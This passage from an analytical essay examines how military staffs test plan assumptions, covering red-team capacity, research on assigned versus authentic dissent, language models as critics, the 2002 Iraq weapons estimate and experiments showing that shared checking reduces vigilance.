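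An entry for the Syrian plan might have looked like this (the details are invented):

- Assumption: the Assad government falls within a year.
- Alternative: it survives for at least five years.
- What depends on the assumption: the forces the plan needs and the neighboring countries that must offer bases.
- Why the planners set the alternative aside: nobody has ordered a plan for it.
- What would reopen the question: the government retakes a major city.

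A commander who read "nobody has ordered a plan for it" could order one. The form would be much less useful if planners learned to write "assessed as unlikely" in every entry, and Gerber offers no evidence that the intelligence directive changed what analysts concluded. Still, the form addresses the obstacle the CENTCOM planners faced and requires only a few lines per assumption.

Gerber would also have planners audit the core assumptions each time they review a plan, and use forecasts to decide when to check them between reviews. For instance, if forecasters cut the odds of Assad's fall from 60 percent to 30, the planners would have to return to the entry before the next review.

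### What capacity remains

Red teams were once fairly common. An Army handbook that OODA Loop reproduces places them in combatant commands and at Army headquarters down to brigade level. Many of their members trained at the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, which the Army opened at Fort Leavenworth in 2004 after early failures in Iraq. In 2020, Coffee or Die reported that the Army was moving the school's $2.5 million budget to other priorities. The school lost its funding in 2021, and Gerber notes that the Army designated no successor.

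Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, reports that a search of the Army's force management system on September 5, 2024, found 235 positions for trained red team members across the active Army, the National Guard and the Army Reserve. Oren does not report how many of these positions were filled or how many of the people in them had attended the school.

The number is probably lower now. Hendell, who has served as red team chief of the 28th Infantry Division, writes in The Forge's *Farewell US Army's Red Team, Long Live Red Teaming* that the Army formally removed red team slots from its divisions in September 2025. Some units may still do the work informally, and there seems to be no public count since the change.

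Doctrine gives red teams uneven attention. Oren counted ten mentions of them in the Army's planning manual, which has more than 400 pages, and 61 in the Marine Corps equivalent. The Air Force publication that Oren checked has two paragraphs on red teams, in which they represent the enemy. The Army figure comes from the manual's superseded 2022 edition, so it may be out of date. Counting mentions is also a poor way to measure capacity. Despite the 61 mentions in its manual, the Marine Corps had closed its red team school at Quantico by the time the Army's school lost its funding, according to Red Team Thinking, a company that sells such training.

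Oren wants the Army to reopen its school and put trained red team members in units down to the battalion. The article addresses part of this request to Training and Doctrine Command, which the Army has inactivated, passing its work to a successor, T2COM, according to the U.S. Army's *Turning the page*. Oren's evidence that red teams improve operations is mostly historical examples and interviews, so it does not show how much a battalion would gain from having one.

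The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* uses "red team" both for groups that play the enemy and for devil's advocates, so it is hard to tell from the name which kind a headquarters has. Gerber reports that many commands kept the red cells that imitate adversaries but dropped the teams that questioned the command's own reasoning. A commander may therefore be told that the staff has a red team when nobody is testing the plan's assumptions.

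### Assigned critics and people who really disagree

Red team members object because it is their job, and everyone present knows this. Psychologists have studied whether such objections work as well as sincere ones. Charlan Nemeth, who began experimenting on this at Berkeley in 1998, describes two studies in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the earlier study, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, and all of them favored a low sum. The experimenters had programmed the messages that each person saw. In some groups, one supposed member sincerely argued for a high sum. In others, the same arguments came from a devil's advocate, whom the experimenter had asked to oppose the majority. Other groups had no dissent.

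Afterward, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the position they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of the devil's advocate. The group did not know the first advocate's real opinion, knew that the second disagreed with the assigned argument, and knew that the third agreed with it. All four followed the same script during eight rounds of discussion about a management problem. Only the groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions. The advocate who agreed with the argument did no better than the other two. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part, because they cannot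 persuade that person to change sides.

Later research partly supports this. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports that, in an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three, real disagreement did more than an assigned devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for information. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey found that groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option. An assigned critic may therefore be more useful when somebody already has doubts.

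Other results are more favorable to assigning a critic. Roberto (2012) and two colleagues gave groups a murder mystery whose solution depended on pooling clues. Groups did much better when one member was assigned to question assumptions and probe the others' thinking. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared two forms of organized dissent in 25 groups working on a planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, in which someone argues for a rival proposal, but they took longer. The comparison did not include groups without organized dissent.

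The studies may disagree because their critics could contribute different things. Nemeth's advocates followed a fixed script, so they could not ask questions that uncovered new information. In the murder mystery, a good question could bring out a clue that someone had not shared. If this is right, a red team will be more useful if it asks the logistics officer for the Afghan army's desertion figures than if it makes a general case for pessimism. None of these experiments used a military staff, and most measured ideas or information searches rather than errors caught.

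A headquarters may also have sincere dissenters it isn't using. In 2015, CENTCOM's senior Iraq analyst and his team disagreed with the official optimism about the war on Islamic State. Some analysts suspected that the command's leaders feared angering the White House with bad news. Zenko argues in *Cooked Islamic State Intelligence and Red Teams* that command staffs are prone to groupthink because of their rigid hierarchy and shared values. He suggests that the White House commission an independent red team. A red team inside the command could at least find out who already doubts an assumption and bring that person to the briefing.

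### What a small team should check

A red team might have time to examine 20 of a plan's 200 factual claims, five of which are false. If it picks the 20 at random and recognizes every error it sees, each false claim has a 90 percent chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all five are left out is about 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the team has about a 41 percent chance of finding at least one.

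| Share of claims examined | Chance of finding at least one of five errors | Errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.5 |
| 20% | 67% | 1 |
| 37% | 90% | 1.85 |
| 50% | 97% | 2.5 |

The middle column overstates the team's usefulness. When it checks 10 percent, the team finds an average of 0.5 errors and leaves 4.5 in the plan. If it recognizes only half of the errors it examines, its chance of finding at least one falls to 23 percent.

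Longer drafts make this worse, though the chance of finding at least one error doesn't show it. If a language model expands the plan to 1,000 claims with 25 errors, a team that can still check only 20 claims has a 40 percent chance of finding at least one, almost the same as before, but it now leaves more than 24 errors behind on average.

It matters more to the commander whether the team finds the error that would make the plan fail. A random 10 percent sample finds any particular error one time in ten. The team can greatly improve those odds by asking, for each claim, what else in the plan would have to change if the claim were false. If one depot has fewer trucks than the draft states, the logistics officer corrects an annex, but if the Afghan army cannot hold, the plan may lose its bases, its supply roads and its timetable for withdrawal.

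Perhaps 20 of the 200 claims support the rest of the plan in this way, and one of the five errors is among them. A red team that identifies and examines all 20 will find that error. If it identifies only 15 of them, it still has a 75 percent chance of finding it. Either way, it will miss most or all of the other four errors, so the staff sections have to check the ordinary claims. This division of labor is sensible because the sections have the records for truck numbers and the red team usually doesn't.

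These figures overstate how well the team would do. Nobody can look up whether a government will fall next year, so the best a red team can do is judge whether the evidence supports the planners' confidence. The team can also miss an assumption that isn't on the planners' list, and planners may never have written down that Afghan soldiers will stay at their posts. The red team should therefore make its own list of what the plan needs to be true.

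### Using AI as the red team

With few trained red teamers left, a headquarters might ask a language model to do their work. Oren thinks AI is not ready for this and cites a Marine Corps Forces Reserve trial of ChatGPT as the red team in a wargame. The officer who described the trial in 2023 found the output impressive at first sight but could see no coherent strategy behind it. The trial is too old to show what current models can do, and it tested playing the enemy rather than checking an estimate. *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education* (Garinet and Murphy, 2026) also concerns playing the enemy, proposing that officers train against AI-generated adversaries.

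An experiment on group decisions is closer to the work of testing assumptions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three strangers choose the best of three job candidates by text chat. Each member knew some facts that the others did not, and the group could identify the right candidate only by combining what its members knew. In two thirds of the groups, a language model summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate when the group agreed too easily.

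All three members chose the right candidate in 33 percent of groups without the model and 57 percent of groups with it. The model had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it must have helped by changing how people used what they already knew. The experiment did not separate the effect of the devil's advocate from the effects of the summaries and prompts, so any of them could account for the gain. A staff could still use a model in the same way, for example to ask whether anyone has seen a recent report on the bridge.

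Rank may weaken the effect. For *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues formed 24 groups in which three people played seniors and one played a junior. In some discussions a model posted counterarguments, and in others it also reworded the junior's private objections and posted them as its own. Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time. One senior said they "just kind of ignored" the model because it was an AI.

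The juniors felt less safe and less satisfied when the model passed on their views. The choices were largely matters of preference, so the seniors were not necessarily wrong, and the ranks were assigned only for the experiment. But a colonel could also take a real captain's doubts about a plan less seriously if they arrived as a chatbot's suggestion.

A model avoids some of the difficulties of the human role because it has no career to protect and can argue a position without the awkwardness a colleague might feel. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that people often argue weakly for views they do not hold. It also describes an earlier experiment in which an AI devil's advocate improved group decisions under some conditions.

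Independence is harder to arrange. The Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* reports that a 2016 joint doctrine note called for human red teams to be "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from the intelligence staff, with a different approval chain for their work. Oren finds that most red teams are inside intelligence sections anyway.

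If the planners drafted with a model, prompting the same model in a new chat to criticize the draft meets little of this standard. Suppose the model's estimate, based on a summary of reports, was that Assad would fall within a year. Given the same summary, the model may produce a fluent case for Assad's survival because someone asked for one, but that case would rest on no new evidence. Using another company's model may help, though different models can make the same errors.

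*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) warns that people can mistake fluent, unanimous advice from several AIs for reliable advice. It also found that a single dissenting AI encouraged people to reconsider.

A headquarters that wants an AI red team to be reasonably independent could work like this:

1. People outside the planning team list the plan's main assumptions from the mission and the original reports, before they read the draft.
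2. They give that list and those reports, without the planners' summaries, to a model that the planners did not use.
3. They check each objection against evidence from someone who did not supply the draft, such as a regional specialist or a unit in the field.
4. They take the objections that survive directly to the commander, and the planners answer in writing.

The team should also test whether the model can tell a good plan from a bad one, because a model told to find ten weaknesses will usually list ten, however good the plan is. The team could give it two versions of an old plan, one with a known false assumption and one with that assumption corrected. If the model raises the same objections to both, checking those objections is not worth much of anyone's time.

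CENTCOM's planners already had two good objections, so more objections would not have solved the command's problem. AI might have helped more by making the alternative plans faster to write. The brigade at Fort Polk went from a discussion at the map to a first-draft order in under an hour, and a rough plan for a Syria in which Assad survived might now take a few days instead of months. The staff would still have to check the plan, and someone would have to make sure the commander saw it.

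## The 2002 Iraq weapons estimate: many reviewers, one source

A red team that works from the planners' own reports can share their mistakes. Similarly, in 2002 several US intelligence agencies approved the conclusion that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories, but nearly all the evidence came from one man, who had made it up.

The conclusion appeared in the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A National Intelligence Estimate is the agencies' most authoritative joint judgment on a question. Two official investigations later reconstructed how the agencies reached the conclusion. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its findings in the *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb,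 known as the WMD Commission, published its findings on Iraq in its *Case Study* (2005).

The drafters had less than three weeks to produce the estimate. They began with text from existing papers and held one all-day meeting with the agencies' analysts on September 25, and the agency heads approved the estimate on October 1. The drafters skipped the usual review by outside experts. The vice chairman of the council in charge told the Senate committee that such experts would only have been an "amen chorus." The committee also found that nobody had used a red team or a devil's advocate to question whether Iraq had active weapons programs.

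### Curveball's reports

The informant, code-named Curveball, was an Iraqi chemical engineer. Germany's foreign intelligence service questioned him but would not let American officials do so, as Drogin and Goetz reported in the Los Angeles Times. The service passed the results to Defense HUMINT, the branch of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that handles human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent other agencies almost 100 reports from Curveball.

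Defense HUMINT considered itself a "conduit" and left analysts to judge Curveball's credibility. They could assess whether his reports were detailed, consistent and technically plausible, but they could not check whether he had seen what he described.

The agencies' wording became firmer over time, as quotations collected by the WMD Commission show:

- December 2000, a special intelligence report: "credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq has produced biological agents, but "we cannot confirm" it.
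- October 2001, CIA weapons analysts: Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents.
- September 2002, CIA director George Tenet to Senate committees: "we know" that Iraq has developed mobile production.
- October 2002, the estimate: Iraq "has" biological weapons, a judgment made with high confidence.

Defense HUMINT had sent out the last of those reports by September 2001, so new information from Curveball contributed little to the later steps. His reports on biological weapons also influenced analysts of chemical weapons, who had been moving toward the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical program. After seeing the reports, they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical weapons too.

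### How repetition looked like corroboration

The estimate attributed the mobile laboratories to multiple sources. There were four, but three of them had supplied only one report each. One of the three took back his account in October 2003, after the invasion. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. Defense HUMINT warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but did not recall his report or attach the warning to it, and by July analysts were using the report again. A foreign service never told US agencies who had provided the last source's information.

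As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts at even odds that the laboratories exist, and thinks each source is four times as likely to report them if they exist as if they don't. A hundred reports from one person count as one source. Four independent sources raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256 to 1, which is a probability of more than 99 percent. If three of the four are worthless, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If the fourth is lying too, the reader is back at even odds.

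A CIA memorandum of December 2002 listed as further support for Curveball that US contractors had reproduced the design he described and that "it works." But according to *Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006), which summarizes research by the bioweapons expert Milton Leitenberg, the contractors had worked from Curveball's description. A working design shows that such a laboratory is possible, but not that Iraq built one. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* also points out that it is unclear what the contractors did.

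Other intelligence confirmed that some buildings were where Curveball had said they were, but a CIA operations officer objected that this proved only that Curveball had been there. Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* describes an argument in which an analyst said she had confirmed many of Curveball's details on the internet, and the officer replied that Curveball had got them there too.

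Support from allied governments was less independent than it seemed, because their intelligence services had been exchanging reports without identifying the sources. Two services could each receive a version of the same informant's story and take the other's report as confirmation. The commission considers this circular corroboration one reason Western services appeared to agree about Iraq. Even in the CIA's own reporting, analysts often could not tell whether a series of reports came from one person or several.

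### Where the doubts stopped

The commission describes only one meeting between an American official and Curveball before the war. Several people nevertheless had reasons to distrust him.

| When | Reason for doubt | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | The American who met Curveball found him hungover and fluent in English, which his handlers had said he did not speak | CIA weapons analysts heard about the drinking informally |
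| 2001 | Satellite images showed a wall across the route that the mobile laboratories supposedly took | Analysts set it aside and speculated that the wall was a temporary Iraqi deception |
| April 2002 | A second foreign service thought parts of his behavior typical of fabricators | CIA weapons analysts, who still trusted his reports |
| Autumn 2002 | A representative of the service handling him told a CIA division chief that he might be a fabricator | A heated CIA meeting in December, where the weapons analyst's view prevailed |
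| January 2003 | The division wrote that the handling service could not vouch for his information | The deputy director's office |

The CIA did not share its operational messages about Curveball with analysts at other agencies, so they could review the claim carefully and still not learn that his handlers had trouble with him.

The division chief told the commission that he had warned Tenet and the deputy director, John McLaughlin, shortly before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the United Nations on February 5, 2003. Neither remembered a warning. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard of the doubts in some form, but thought the criticism had become milder as it moved up the chain of command and into writing. It found no evidence that anyone told Powell about the doubts, though he had spent days trying to remove weak claims from his speech.

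After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995 and had been outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a production site. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports.

### The aluminum tubes

The Energy Department reached its own judgment on another important claim in the estimate. In 2001, US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes, 81 millimeters in diameter with walls 3.3 millimeters thick. On April 10, the CIA concluded that the tubes had little use except in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it.

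The Energy Department's specialists disagreed the next day. The tubes were half as wide as the centrifuge that Iraq had tested in 1990, and nobody had seen Iraq buying the other parts that so many centrifuges would need. By May 9, the specialists had decided that rockets were a better explanation. Iraq had long made 81-millimeter rockets from tubes with the same diameter and wall thickness, and had 160,000 such tubes on hand in 1989.

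The department could dissent because it did not depend on the CIA for its evidence. It had its own centrifuge expertise and could use international inspectors' records of an Iraqi factory. After the authorities seized a shipment of the tubes in June 2001, specialists could also measure and test samples. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*, centrifuge experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency independently reached the same view.

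The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, wrongly judged the tubes to be poor material for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. The Energy Department had published them in a paper in August 2001, which the analysts said they never received.

The DIA's support was weaker still, because it drew on the CIA's work. In August 2001 it compared the tubes with a 1950s centrifuge design and gave that design's wall thickness as 2.8 millimeters. The true figure, about 1 millimeter, was publicly available, according to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, but the wrong one still appeared in the estimate.

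### Why the specialists lost

The CIA largely controlled what senior officials heard about the tubes. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence counted at least nine more CIA papers on them between July 2001 and July 2002, none of which added support for the centrifuge theory. Analysts at other agencies could not see most of these papers, so they could not respond to them. The CIA also tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department. "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove," a CIA analyst told the committee.

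About ten agencies had one vote each when they met to settle the estimate, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003). The Energy Department's vote on centrifuges therefore counted no more than the vote of an agency with no centrifuge experts. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau joined the Energy Department's dissent.

The Energy Department also weakened its own position by agreeing that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program. It relied on evidence other than the tubes, including reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. One of its analysts denied any political pressure but told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't reviving the program. The CIA and DIA would not have reached the same conclusion without the tubes.

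| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough? | Was Iraq reviving its nuclear program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and DIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy Department | No | Yes | Yes |
| State Department | No | No | Not shown |

If each row had one vote, the conclusion would win two to one even though each reason would lose by the same margin. The CIA won the real vote on the tubes because other agencies supported it, but the phrase "most agencies believe" still hid that they agreed for incompatible reasons. A military staff could make the same mistake if it recorded only whether each section concurred with a plan, not why.

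Unlike the doubts about Curveball, the dissent on the tubes reached President Bush. Waas (2006), in *What Bush Was Told About Iraq*, reports that it was in the one-page summary Bush received in early October 2002. The majority did not have to answer it. International inspectors later found that the evidence in Iraq fit the rocket explanation, and the CIA suggested that Iraq had fooled the inspectors.

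### How far the comparison with a language model goes

Having separate organizations review the claim about mobile laboratories added reviewers but almost no independent evidence. Reviewers with independent expertise did dissent over the tubes, but their expertise did not ensure that anyone acted on the dissent.

A headquarters has the first of these problems when six staff sections draft with the same model or from the same model-written summary. The officers may not realize they share a source, just as the people who coordinated the 2002 estimate did not know how much of the biological assessment depended on one informant.

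Plausibility can mislead in the same way. The estimate described Curveball as "credible," apparently in the sense only that his account was technically possible. A model's draft can also describe something that is technically possible but false.

A staff can question its model as often as it likes, whereas American officials waited four years to question Curveball. The staff can also change which documents the model receives. Suppose a draft puts six enemy batteries across the river. The staff removes one drone report and runs the prompt several more times. If every new draft omits the batteries, the claim probably depended on that report, and an intelligence officer can check the report. If the batteries remain, the figure may come from another document or from the model itself.

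A staff can also compare the draft with its source documents, at least where the model worked from documents, though a faithful summary of a false document will also be false. Most of what Curveball said had no document behind it. The claim that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger did rest on documents, which the US embassy in Rome received on October 9, 2002. CIA analysts did not obtain copies for months. When the International Atomic Energy Agency saw the papers, it immediately recognized them as forgeries. One paper referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000," which was a Friday.

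### Disclosing sources and assumptions

Several reforms were meant to make weak sourcing easier to see. In September 2004, the CIA began giving analysts more context about the human sources behind its reports. The National Intelligence Council started requiring the agency that collected a piece of information to verify its source before the information could be used in an estimate. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the rule Gerber would extend to military plans, covers assumptions as well as sourcing.

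AI drafts could similarly record the model and the documents behind each important claim. A commander could then see if six matching estimates all came from one summary. This might not change the mind of someone already convinced. The CIA's weapons analysts knew about many of the problems with Curveball and believed him anyway. Disclosure would have been more useful to Powell and to analysts at other agencies, who did not know about them.

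Defense HUMINT also began attaching warnings to the reports of known fabricators. But as of March 2005, according to the WMD Commission, the agencies still could not electronically trace which finished papers relied on which sources. A headquarters that keeps its documents and drafts in one system could record from the start which sources each draft uses. If the engineers learned at 1500 that a bridge report was wrong, they could then look up every estimate and order that used it.

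## When several people check the same thing: experiments on shared responsibility

Most of the agencies behind the Iraq estimate had little independent evidence on the mobile laboratories. But even checkers who have their own evidence may not use it if they know someone else is checking too. People put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Two officers who err independently should miss far fewer false claims than one, but that assumes each works as hard in a pair as alone.

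### Pairs who watch a machine

Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist at the Technische Universität Berlin, tested this assumption in two experiments. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system. Some checked it alone and others shared the checking with a partner. Some of those with partners expected only the team to be evaluated, while others expected individual feedback afterward.

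Participants who expected only a team evaluation made fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25 percent fewer of the system's failures. Even their combined results were no better than one person's. Those who expected individual feedback checked about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did benefit from a second person.

A drop of 25 percent would remove most of the benefit of a second checker. Suppose two officers would each catch 80 percent of false claims when working alone. If they worked just as hard together and erred independently, they would catch 96 percent. If each caught only 60 percent because the other was there, they would catch 84 percent. The headquarters would then use twice the labor to gain 4 percentage points instead of 16. If each officer caught more than about 89 percent alone, the same drop would make the pair do worse than one officer working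 alone.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey counted the checks people made on an automated system. They had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Participants ordered chemicals, changed coolant and supervised a system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. The system made 144 diagnoses, and participants could verify each one by opening two readings.

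People working alone verified 112 diagnoses on average, and people who believed they shared the job with a partner verified 85. Each pair covered 125 different diagnoses between them, but with so few participants this small lead over one person could easily be chance. The pairs made about 169 checks, 50 percent more than one person, for 11 percent more coverage. Most of the pairs' lead came in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked more, while those with partners checked slightly less.

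The system never made a mistake in this experiment, so the numbers measure how much participants checked its work but not whether they would have caught errors. Nearly all the participants were students, who had less at stake than officers planning a real operation.

### Looking without seeing

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that a headquarters could detect loafing by recording how long its officers spend on each draft. Participants searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the software could record where they looked and for how long.

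Half the participants worked alone. The others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first, with red marks on the defects. The experimenters had actually placed the marks. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images, but five defects in the last 80 were unmarked.

People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, while people working after the robot found 3.30. The second group missed more than twice as many, although both groups uncovered about 90 percent of each image and spent about the same time on it. Both groups also said they had worked hard and felt responsible. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch suggest that people working after the robot kept moving the square but paid less attention to what it revealed.

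Shared responsibility may not be the whole explanation. People working alone had to find every defect themselves, so they kept getting practice. Those who worked after the robot had seen 240 images without an unmarked defect, so they had good reason to expect none. The final sample was also small, at 42 people. But whatever caused the misses, an officer who reviews AI drafts is in much the same position as the people who worked after the robot.

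The same can happen when the first checker is human. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch describe a 2022 experiment in which two people checked chemical products one after the other. When the first was almost always right, the second checked less and less often and missed more of the remaining defects than someone working alone.

A better model could therefore help less than its error rate suggests. If a draft has ten false claims and the checker misses one in five, two get through. If a better model makes only five false claims but the checker has relaxed and misses two in five, two still get through.

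### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have used double-checks for decades, often requiring a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it. In an independent double-check, each nurse checks the drug and dose without hearing the other's answer. In a primed double-check, the first nurse says something like "this is 5 milligrams of morphine" and the second confirms it.

Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking is better than single-checking. Of the three good-quality studies, one found that double-checking was associated with fewer errors, one found no association, and one measured only whether nurses followed the double-checking policy. Few of the 13 studies distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

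That distinction mattered at a children's hospital in Sydney, where observers followed 298 nurses through 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses and explained step by step how to do it. Nurses did a double-check almost every time, but only 36 checks were independent and 3,296 were primed. Counting minor departures from procedure, the error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without one. Each check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, which added up to about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

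So a headquarters could require two signatures on every estimate and still have only one real check. If the logistics officer says "three hours for the convoy, sound right?" and the engineer nods, the form looks the same as if both had worked out the time.

Truly independent checks work better, though not as well as simple probability would predict. In a randomized simulation, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals checked sets of medications containing planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes in pairs whose members checked independently.

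| Nurses' experience | Errors found by one nurse | Errors found by an independent pair |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years | 73.0% | 67.0% |

If two nurses each caught 66.3 percent of errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch almost 89 percent. They actually caught 77.7 percent. Some of the shortfall came from reduced effort. Early-career nurses found 26 percent more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. If the whole shortfall had come from missing the same errors, the correlation between the two nurses' misses would be about 0.5.

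The decline for early-career pairs in the table could be chance, and experienced nurses gained so much partly because they scored surprisingly low when working alone. Even so, the simulation gives little support to the idea that a second signature makes up for inexperience. A staff full of new captains may be tempted to use one that way.

Some researchers who have run such a simulation want hospitals to stop requiring double-checks. In Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, they cite an evaluation of ending mandatory double-checks of high-risk drugs. Errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 children. This is good evidence against the requirement as nurses were carrying it out, but much weaker evidence against independent checks if most of the abandoned checks were primed, as in Sydney.

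Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip double-checks or do them less rigorously. Contributing factors include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and the belief that a particular drug is low-risk. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question what a senior colleague has prepared. All of these have equivalents in a brigade headquarters at night. Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving mandatory double-checks for higher-risk situations and giving nurses the time and staffing to do them independently.

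### The volunteer's dilemma

People can also have sensible reasons to leave a check to others. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this incentive in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everyone benefits if at least one person does a chore.

Suppose several section chiefs receive the same draft, with a claim any of them could check. The check takes five minutes (*c*). If at least one chief does it, each of them avoids 20 minutes of rework (*b*). Every chief would rather do the check than have nobody do it, but would prefer that somebody else do it.

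Let *q* be the chance that any one of the *N* chiefs skips the check. A chief who checks always gets *b* − *c*. A chief who skips gets *b* unless all the others skip too, for an average of *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)). In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, all the chiefs skip with the same probability and none can do better by changing it. Checking and skipping must then be equally good, so *q*^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody checks is *q*^*N*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

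With *c*/*b* at 0.25, the results are:

| Possible checkers | Chance that each one checks | Checks made, on average | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 1.5 | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 1.5 | 19% |
| 12 | 12% | 1.4 | 22% |

Six chiefs do about as much checking in total as two, but leave the claim unchecked three times as often. Sending the draft to more people makes the claim more likely to go unchecked here because each has more reason to think somebody else will check it.

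The game assumes that one check is always enough, that all the chiefs have the same to gain and lose, and that they decide without talking to one another. Real chiefs can ask one another who has looked at the convoy. The game also treats checking as all or nothing, so it can't represent the people in the circuit board experiment who looked at nearly everything and noticed less.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey also cite the political scientist Scott Sagan, who supposed that each added person lowers individual reliability by about 15 percent. By this calculation, two or three people would still be more reliable than one, but a larger crew would eventually do worse than a single person.

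Naming a checker, as the captains of the 101st Airborne recommend, changes what the chiefs do even without a penalty. If the engineer's name is on the claim, the other chiefs expect the engineer to check it, so they skip it themselves. The engineer knows this, so skipping the check now means losing 20 minutes to save five. This arrangement was already an equilibrium of the game, but without a name the chiefs had no way to agree on who would check.

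Naming one person works only if that person has enough to lose. If a late convoy leaves a battalion without fuel but has no consequences for the engineer on the brigade staff, the engineer's own *b* may be less than five minutes. The commander then has to give the engineer a reason to check, for instance by recording who checked which claim and going through the misses with them afterward.

Such a record can also help when a headquarters wants several people to check. Suppose it makes skipping the check as unwelcome to a chief as four minutes of work, whether or not the claim turns out to be false. The net burden of checking falls from five minutes to one, and the chance that none of six chiefs checks falls from 19 percent to less than 3. This fits Cymek's 2018 experiments, in which expecting individual feedback was enough to restore the pairs' advantage.

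### The same draft in front of everyone

Accountability does less to reduce anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen. A conscientious officer whose name is on the claim can still be anchored, and several officers who read the same draft are all pulled toward the same number.

For example, suppose a draft gives a convoy three hours for a trip that will take five. Working separately, three officers would have estimated four, five and six hours. Each would object if the draft differed from their own figure by more than 90 minutes, so two would object. But they read the draft first, and each moves halfway toward it, to 3.5, 4 and 4.5 hours. Now nobody objects. Taking the middle estimate wouldn't fix the error, because it has fallen from the correct five hours to four.

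How much a checker defers to an AI seems to depend on what the checker sees. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether sentences were factually correct, with different kinds of help from an AI model. They tended to rely on it too much when they saw its verdict along with its evidence and reasoning, or with its stated confidence. When they saw only the evidence, or a debate between opposing verdicts, they did about as well as unaided people on the items the model got wrong. The raters worked individually, but if several officers follow the same wrong verdict, they will make the same error.

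This suggests giving a second checker the movement table and the bridge report without the draft's conclusion. Putting a well-argued explanation beside each claim might make the checking worse, though many staffs would probably ask for one.

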